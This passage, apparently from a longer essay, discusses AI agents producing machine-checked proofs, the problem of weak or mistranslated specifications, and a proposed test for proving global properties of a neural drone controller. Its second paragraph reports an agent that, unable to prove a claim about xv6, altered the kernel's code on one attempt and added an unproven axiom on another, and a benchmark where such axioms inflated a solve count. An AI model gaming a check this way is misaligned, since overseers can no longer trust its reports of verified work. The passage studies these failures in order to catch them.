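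Mistakes in specifications are common. Among the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations of the original. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved in the language SPARK. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a secret-key calculation had parts in the wrong order. The proofs were correct, but they missed these errors because nobody had specified the relevant property.

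Agents may also change the problem when they get stuck. While working on xv6, an agent tried to prove a claim about how the kernel allocates files, which a bug in the kernel made unprovable. On one attempt it altered the kernel's code, and on another it added an axiom. Rocq accepts axioms without proof, but an automatic report of the axioms behind the main theorem exposed the addition. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs, but only 89 when the count excluded solutions with disallowed axioms.

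A list of axioms cannot show whether the statement being proved is right. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program can satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another, and these proofs revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs would not reveal the swapped limits, because every network satisfies the resulting rule. The CLEVER benchmark compares an AI-written specification with a reference version in Lean, but *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, found errors in the scoring.

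Two simple tests would catch the swapped limits. An engineer can search for an input that meets the condition, and try to prove the written rule for a network known to break the intended one. If that proof succeeds, the written rule is too weak. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran a similar check because their theorem would hold even for a machine that never prints anything. They ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. They also compared their hardware model with an emulator, a simulated processor and a physical board.

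Agents should not be the only ones to run such tests. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the agents' own checks passed faulty work, and only independent review, comparison with other programs and deliberately inserted bugs exposed the errors. People also have to read the final statement, which is manageable when it is short, even if the proof is a million lines long. But nobody has a precise statement of a rule such as "report every pedestrian".

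### A result that would settle the dispute

The optimists would have a clear success if an AI system produced a machine-checked proof that a trained network has a global property, in a case no branch-and-bound tool can handle. A global property covers every input the network may meet, not just those close to one picture. A good candidate is the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves freely in three dimensions, the case that came to a trillion boxes in the section on training.

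For this test, developers must train the controller for its task without designing it to have a short proof, and people must agree on the statement to be proved before the search starts. The branch-and-bound tools should get at least as much compute as the AI system uses to find and check its proof. Researchers should then repeat the test with larger controllers. If the AI-written proofs grow slowly while the case trees grow rapidly, AI has reduced the work needed to verify this kind of network. If the AI system finds only proofs about as long as the case trees, the sceptics' view gains support, though a shorter proof that the system missed could still exist.
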